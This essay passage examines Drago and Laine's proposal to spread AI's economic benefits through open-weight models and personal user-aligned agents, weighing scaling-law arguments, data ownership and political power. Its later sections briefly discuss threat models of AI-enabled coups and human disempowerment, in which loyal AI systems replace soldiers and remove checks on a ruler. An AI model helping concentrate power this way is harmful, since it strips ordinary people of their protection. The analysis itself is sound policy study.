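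Silo and Trellis give a customer privacy and a model that reflects their own knowledge. The customer still depends on a chip maker, whose keys make the privacy check trustworthy, and on whoever owns the data centre. Open weights reduce dependence on the data centre's owner because the customer can take the same model to another host. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* shows that such hosts can be small. Umans had K3 running on the day of its release, although K3 was the largest model it had operated and, unlike larger providers, it had no partnership with Moonshot and so no early access. It tried five ways of arranging the hardware in the following week.

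Customers also depend on whoever trains the base model. Moonshot could keep its next model private, and the copies people already have would gradually fall behind. Drago and Laine's answer is distributed training. Willison cites a CNBC report in which a source put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, though CNBC couldn't verify the figure. If it is right, a university or a large cooperative could afford that, but a household couldn't. The figure probably leaves out earlier research and failed runs. Someone would still have to pay for training with either Silo or Trellis.

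### Whether cheap AI would be good enough

None of this would help people much if richer competitors always had far better AI. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap will eventually close. They compare two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps its budget constant and the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the first developer's effective computing power grows about 3.9-fold a year and the second's about 14-fold.

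They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. By the scaling law they use, ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the loss that training can still remove. After t years, the gap between the two developers is proportional to

3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

This starts at zero and peaks after a little over three years. It then shrinks because both terms approach zero, and after ten years it is less than half its peak. Under an older scaling law, the peak comes at about ten years.

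The evidence so far supports the argument better for running models than for training them. On one benchmark, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best available. Among open models, the gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing, though the data were sparse. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their result holds for reinforcement learning or for training on data that models generate themselves, and much recent progress has come from these methods. Their calculation assumes that better algorithms reach everyone. If AI speeds up research mainly inside the company that owns it, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, the poorer developer would catch up more slowly.

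A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap lasts depends on what people want from AI. If performance has a ceiling, as a test score does, the gap eventually vanishes. If it has no ceiling, the gap lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power). In the paper's example, one programmer checks an agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so cheap models eventually suffice. Another wants the agent to handle the longest possible task, and will always gain from a more expensive model. Similarly, a cheap phone can now beat any human chess champion, but it would still lose to a stronger chess program.

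Competition can preserve the advantage of the rich even where performance has a ceiling. If a contract goes to whichever AI does best, the leading model can win every time by a tiny margin, and a worker's agent could become excellent and still never get the job.

In a footnote to the essay, Drago and Laine ask whether companies with more money would simply buy "super-powerful AIs that steamroll those with merely powerful AIs", and answer that it depends on whether returns to intelligence increase or diminish. They think returns are sometimes very high, especially in races such as quantitative finance or being first to a scientific discovery. In other cases extra intelligence helps little, because success depends on having a particular piece of information, on changing something physical, or on a system too chaotic to predict. They know of no general argument that either case matters more.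 Their strategy therefore has the best chance in work where a person knows something that a richer competitor's AI cannot find out, and the worst chance where everyone has the same information and only whoever has the best answer gets paid.

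## The second stage: personal AI agents and broad ownership

Drago and Laine want people to earn a living from private knowledge of this kind once their labour no longer earns a wage. In the second stage of Diffuse, each person would have a user-aligned model that learns their goals, judgement and taste in detail and does business on their behalf. The essays describe the idea in little more than a paragraph and leave out most of the economics.

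### How an economy of personal agents would work

Most alignment work aims at a general idea of human values or, more often in practice, at a company's policy. Users add the rest in their instructions. The Intelligence Curse argues that instructions won't be enough for an agent that acts for someone across most of the economy. For example, a woman who has traded second-hand furniture for twenty years knows which dealers exaggerate and what her regular customers will pay for a scratched table, but she couldn't put everything she knows into a prompt. A user-aligned model would learn it from her messages, sales records and corrections. It could then look for stock, bargain and resell around the clock, and ask her when it was unsure.

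A personal AI agent's earnings would go to its owner. The state would tax that income instead of the agent's activity, which would give the state a reason to want the owner to prosper.

The ban on AI systems owning assets or sitting on boards would also keep them out of executive jobs. Drago and Laine admit that it "sounds silly now", but they want the principle in law before companies are tempted to hand over these roles. The ban would ensure that every chain of ownership ends with a human. However, it would not spread ownership, because one person could still own a million agents. Enforcing it would also require a way to tell whether a real person is behind an account or a company. Drago and Laine suggest anonymous biometric tokens, like those of the World Network (formerly Worldcoin). A token can show that the furniture trader is a real person, but not that she makes any of the decisions.

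Her model is valuable because of the data behind it. Drago and Laine even mention deliberately obscuring such data to keep it from the big developers' systems. They also propose marketplaces where people could trade their data. The trader might charge a retailer for each price her model suggests. If she sold her sales records outright, the retailer could train its own model and stop buying from her. Charging per suggestion is safer, but a retailer that buys enough suggestions can train a model on those too.

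### What a personal model adds

Suppose a general model can write a report that sells for $100, and someone's personal agent can write a better one that sells for $110 at the same cost. The person's contribution is worth $10. If next year's general model can write the $110 report, that contribution is worth nothing, even though the personal agent is as good as it was before.

A margin of $10 on each report could still support someone whose agent sold 5,000 reports a year. But other people's agents can expand just as easily. The best accountant in a town can serve perhaps fifty clients, which leaves plenty of work for the second best. An agent with the same judgement could serve the whole town. To compete, most people's agents would therefore have to know something that the leading agents don't, such as the habits of particular customers.

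There is some evidence that a model can learn to write like a particular person. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that can run entirely on the user's own hardware. A language model writes an instruction that could have produced each of the user's old emails, and fine-tuning teaches the assistant to turn those instructions back into the emails. When it drafts a new message, the assistant can also look up similar old ones. Fewer than 100 emails were enough for a convincing imitation, and the training could run on a free Google Colab account. But imitating someone's style is much easier than reproducing judgement that a customer would pay for.

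In *Guardian Angels* (2026), Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposes a model that emulates one person's values and preferences well enough to do nearly all of that person's work. This is closer to what Drago and Laine have in mind. Gwern says chatbots are still poor at this. GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to understand Gwern's writing better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model was far more intelligent and had millions more tokens of that writing to draw on. Putting 100,000 tokens of it into the prompt didn't help. Gwern blames the training that gives every chatbot the same agreeable personality, and also fixed weights, which prevent a model from permanently learning from a correction.

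The proposed system would start from a model without such a fixed personality and keep fine-tuning it on new text from the user, a technique called dynamic evaluation. It would ask the user questions when it was unsure, many at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day.

If Gwern is right about chatbots, general models lack something that personal ones could supply. But the evidence is one writer's experience, and Gwern has founded a startup to pursue the idea. In summer 2026 Gwern was still exploring a first prototype, a model of under 100 billion parameters fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of text. A promising result would be an essay, written from a one-sentence prompt, that Gwern could publish without heavy revision. That would be a harder test than Panza's, because the model would have to match what the writer thinks as well as the writer's style.

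Such a model would also be expensive. Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, and estimates that constant updating at least triples the cost of running a model. If a personalized model cost $1,000 a month and a general model did the same work for a third of that, personalization would cost an extra $8,000 a year. At $10 a report, it would take 800 reports a year to cover the difference. Gwern expects falling prices to offset the cost of updating, and fairly quickly.

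Gwern suggests that the main differences between people, in personality or moral values, may come to only a few thousand bits, less than a page of text. A well-chosen set of questions could then capture most of them, which would make a personal model easier to build. But it would also make a person's taste easy to copy, which is a less obvious problem for Drago and Laine. The furniture trader's knowledge of her customers is a better basis for an income than her taste, since there is more of it and it keeps changing.

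Gwern is also pessimistic about leaving people in the loop. A system can't run much faster than its slowest step allows, so a programmer who reviews the work of ten AI instances can't compete with 10,000 instances that nobody reviews. Gwern's solution is to have the user settle only the hardest questions, which could leave the AI to do more than 99% of the work alone. Drago and Laine hope that agents will rely on their users' judgement, which would keep users involved in creating value. But the better an agent learns that judgement, the less it needs the user. If it learned her judgement perfectly, her only remaining role would be to own the agent, and her income would depend on whether she really owned it.

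### Who keeps the income

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel makes a similar case for personal models in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, an essay dated June 2025 but evidently written in 2026. Raffel supports moving from the large providers to local, open-weight models because it would give users more control, but doubts that this alone would save jobs. If a company can cheaply give the work to an AI, it has no obvious reason to keep an employee who has a local model. Raffel suspects that many companies would replace employees even if the AI did the job somewhat worse.

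Raffel's answer is a "Colin model" that knows his tastes and can reproduce his writing. Ideally, the model would make its owner more valuable, because employers could access it only by working with that person. He adds that this requires a way to stop people from stealing such models.

An employer may not need to steal a worker's agent, because much of an office worker's judgement is recorded in emails and documents that the employer already has. Panza's result suggests that a hundred emails would be enough to copy the worker's style, and years of records might be enough to copy much more. The Intelligence Curse lists policies for Diffuse, but none of them sets out who owns a model trained on an employee's work. Without such a rule, employers would probably claim these models, as they usually claim the work itself. The furniture trader is better off because she owns her records. Diffuse might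 therefore work for freelancers and small firms while doing little for most employees.

The company that hosts a personal model could also take part of the income. If the trader's agent earns her an extra $10 per sale and she can't move it elsewhere, the host can raise its price by almost $10 per sale before she has a reason to stop using it. Open weights let her leave the host if she can take her fine-tuned version with her. Gwern thinks few people will want to run their own servers, and expects personal models to run on tamper-proof rented machines similar to those Workshop Labs used for Silo.

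The best open base models come from companies with large resources, many of them Chinese, and Raffel also worries that these companies will share less as costs rise. Raffel wants governments to fund open models that people can easily run and personalize. This would make users less dependent on any company's business plan, though more dependent on the state.

### From Workshop Labs to Thinking Machines

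Drago and Laine tried to build personal models themselves at Workshop Labs, which joined Thinking Machines in April 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines with other OpenAI alumni. The company raised $2 billion in its first five months, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.

It has since published two open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced the larger one, Inkling, on July 15. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 490 GB, roughly a third as much as Kimi K3's. They would fit on the pair of Macs that ran Kimi K2 Thinking, so a small group could own the hardware to run it. The company had released the smaller model, Inkling-Small, by the end of July. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it argued for releasing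 open models in stages.

The move may be good for Diffuse. Thinking Machines can train its own base models and has published the weights, so the team no longer has to rely on Moonshot. The move may also be a sign that small independent builders struggle, since a company founded to serve individuals didn't stay independent for long. The public record doesn't settle which interpretation is closer to the truth.

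Who the customers are now matters more. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes Inkling as a bet that enterprises want AI they can customize, even if it isn't the strongest available. Gwern likewise thinks Thinking Machines and Workshop Labs seem focused on simple business uses, such as fine-tuning on a company's internal data. Raffel says personal models were roughly Workshop Labs' original mission, but is unsure whether the team still works on them. Individuals can fine-tune Inkling too, but a business that fine-tunes it on its staff's documents gets the kind of model that Drago and Laine wanted the staff to own.

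### Whether ownership would protect people politically

Even a good income from an agent might not give people much power. The LessWrong commenter who argued that democracy rests on the economic and military relevance of the masses also found it hard to think of technology that would preserve it. Another comment set a very strict standard for such technology. It would have to extend people's brains in a way that could never function without them, and "AI agents is clearly not that".

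This standard is too strict for the first stage of Diffuse, since a tool can keep its user necessary for years without being part of anyone's brain, but it does reveal a real weakness in the second stage. Workers have leverage because production stops when they strike, whereas a user-aligned agent can keep working after someone redirects its earnings to another account. The furniture trader would keep some leverage as long as her agent needed fresh information from her, but otherwise she would depend on courts and police to protect her property.

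Beren Millidge made a broader version of this argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), which predates the April essays and so does not respond to Diffuse. Millidge compares humans who own capital in an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when industrialization began but lost their dominance to the people who ran the new industries. The comparison is imperfect because aristocrats couldn't train industrialists to share their goals, but it shows that a group can start with most of the wealth and still lose control.

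Laine seems to accept much of this. In a LessWrong discussion of an earlier post, Laine wrote that humans' main advantage over superintelligent AI would be that they start out owning a lot, and that their chances of survival look poor if property rights are weak. Laine would also advise most people to put social connections ahead of money, partly because money alone may not help in a world where politics decides who gets what.

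Taxing people who own agents may not make the state depend on those owners again either. If the trader keeps $10 from a sale of $110 and pays 30% tax on it, the state gets $3 from her. Most of the other $100 may go to companies that supply computing power, models and electricity. If those companies are very profitable, the state will get most of its revenue from them. By Drago and Laine's test, the intelligence curse could then develop even in a country where everyone owned an agent.

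A better political argument for broad ownership is that it might make the rich more willing to accept democracy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites resist democracy less when they are less afraid of the policies ordinary people would vote for, or more afraid of revolt. People who own part of the AI economy have less reason to vote for seizing it, so the rich might fear their votes less. This would help most where voters already have power.

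Military power is harder to replace. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a LessWrong post that doesn't discuss Diffuse, links democracy to the military importance of ordinary people. A commenter disagreed about the history, arguing that liberty grows when the best soldiers come from a large, well-trained class rather than when armies consist of interchangeable peasants. Autonomous weapons would be a threat on either account, because they would reduce the need for soldiers of both kinds.

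Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is also not a response to the essays, argues that the need for human workers naturally spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could remove that check, especially if they replaced soldiers. This complicates Drago and Laine's proposal because a user-aligned model is loyal to one person, who could be a head of state. Drago has written that powerful organizations will probably build systems that obey them anyway, since a system that refused to help concentrate power would be hard to sell to corporations. If so, giving everyone else loyal agents would make power more equal, though an agent that trades furniture for its user could not counter a head of state's drones.

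The LessWrong commenter who considered coups, propaganda and lobbying more urgent than lost economic power was therefore pointing to a danger that personal agents don't address. Laine replied that coups and lobbying become much easier as people's economic role disappears, so preserving that role is part of the defence. This is convincing for the first stage, while a government still needs people to work, but less so for the second, when the agents would do the work and the leaders of a successful coup could take them over. Laine also conceded that the essays deal with propaganda only in passing.

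Personal models might at least help people make their views known. Drago and Laine suggest that the models could convey the public's views to policymakers, serving as "digital advocates", an idea they credit to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Gwern would let such agents take part in politics directly and consult their owners only when unsure. Antoine Vergne has called for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, deliberate on public questions. An assembly gives its members a say regardless of their income or wealth, and it is harder to tamper with than a model on a rented server. However, a government could ignore both agents and assemblies.

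Laine has suggested that a ruling class's idea of itself can sometimes protect other people. Laine cites the historian Christopher Brown, who argues that early opposition to slavery in Britain owed more to Britons' view of themselves as a uniquely free people than to concern for the enslaved. In a scenario Laine wrote about the coming decades, the American elite's belief that they are a freedom-loving people does much to prevent the worst outcomes. Such a belief could protect people whether or not they owned an agent.
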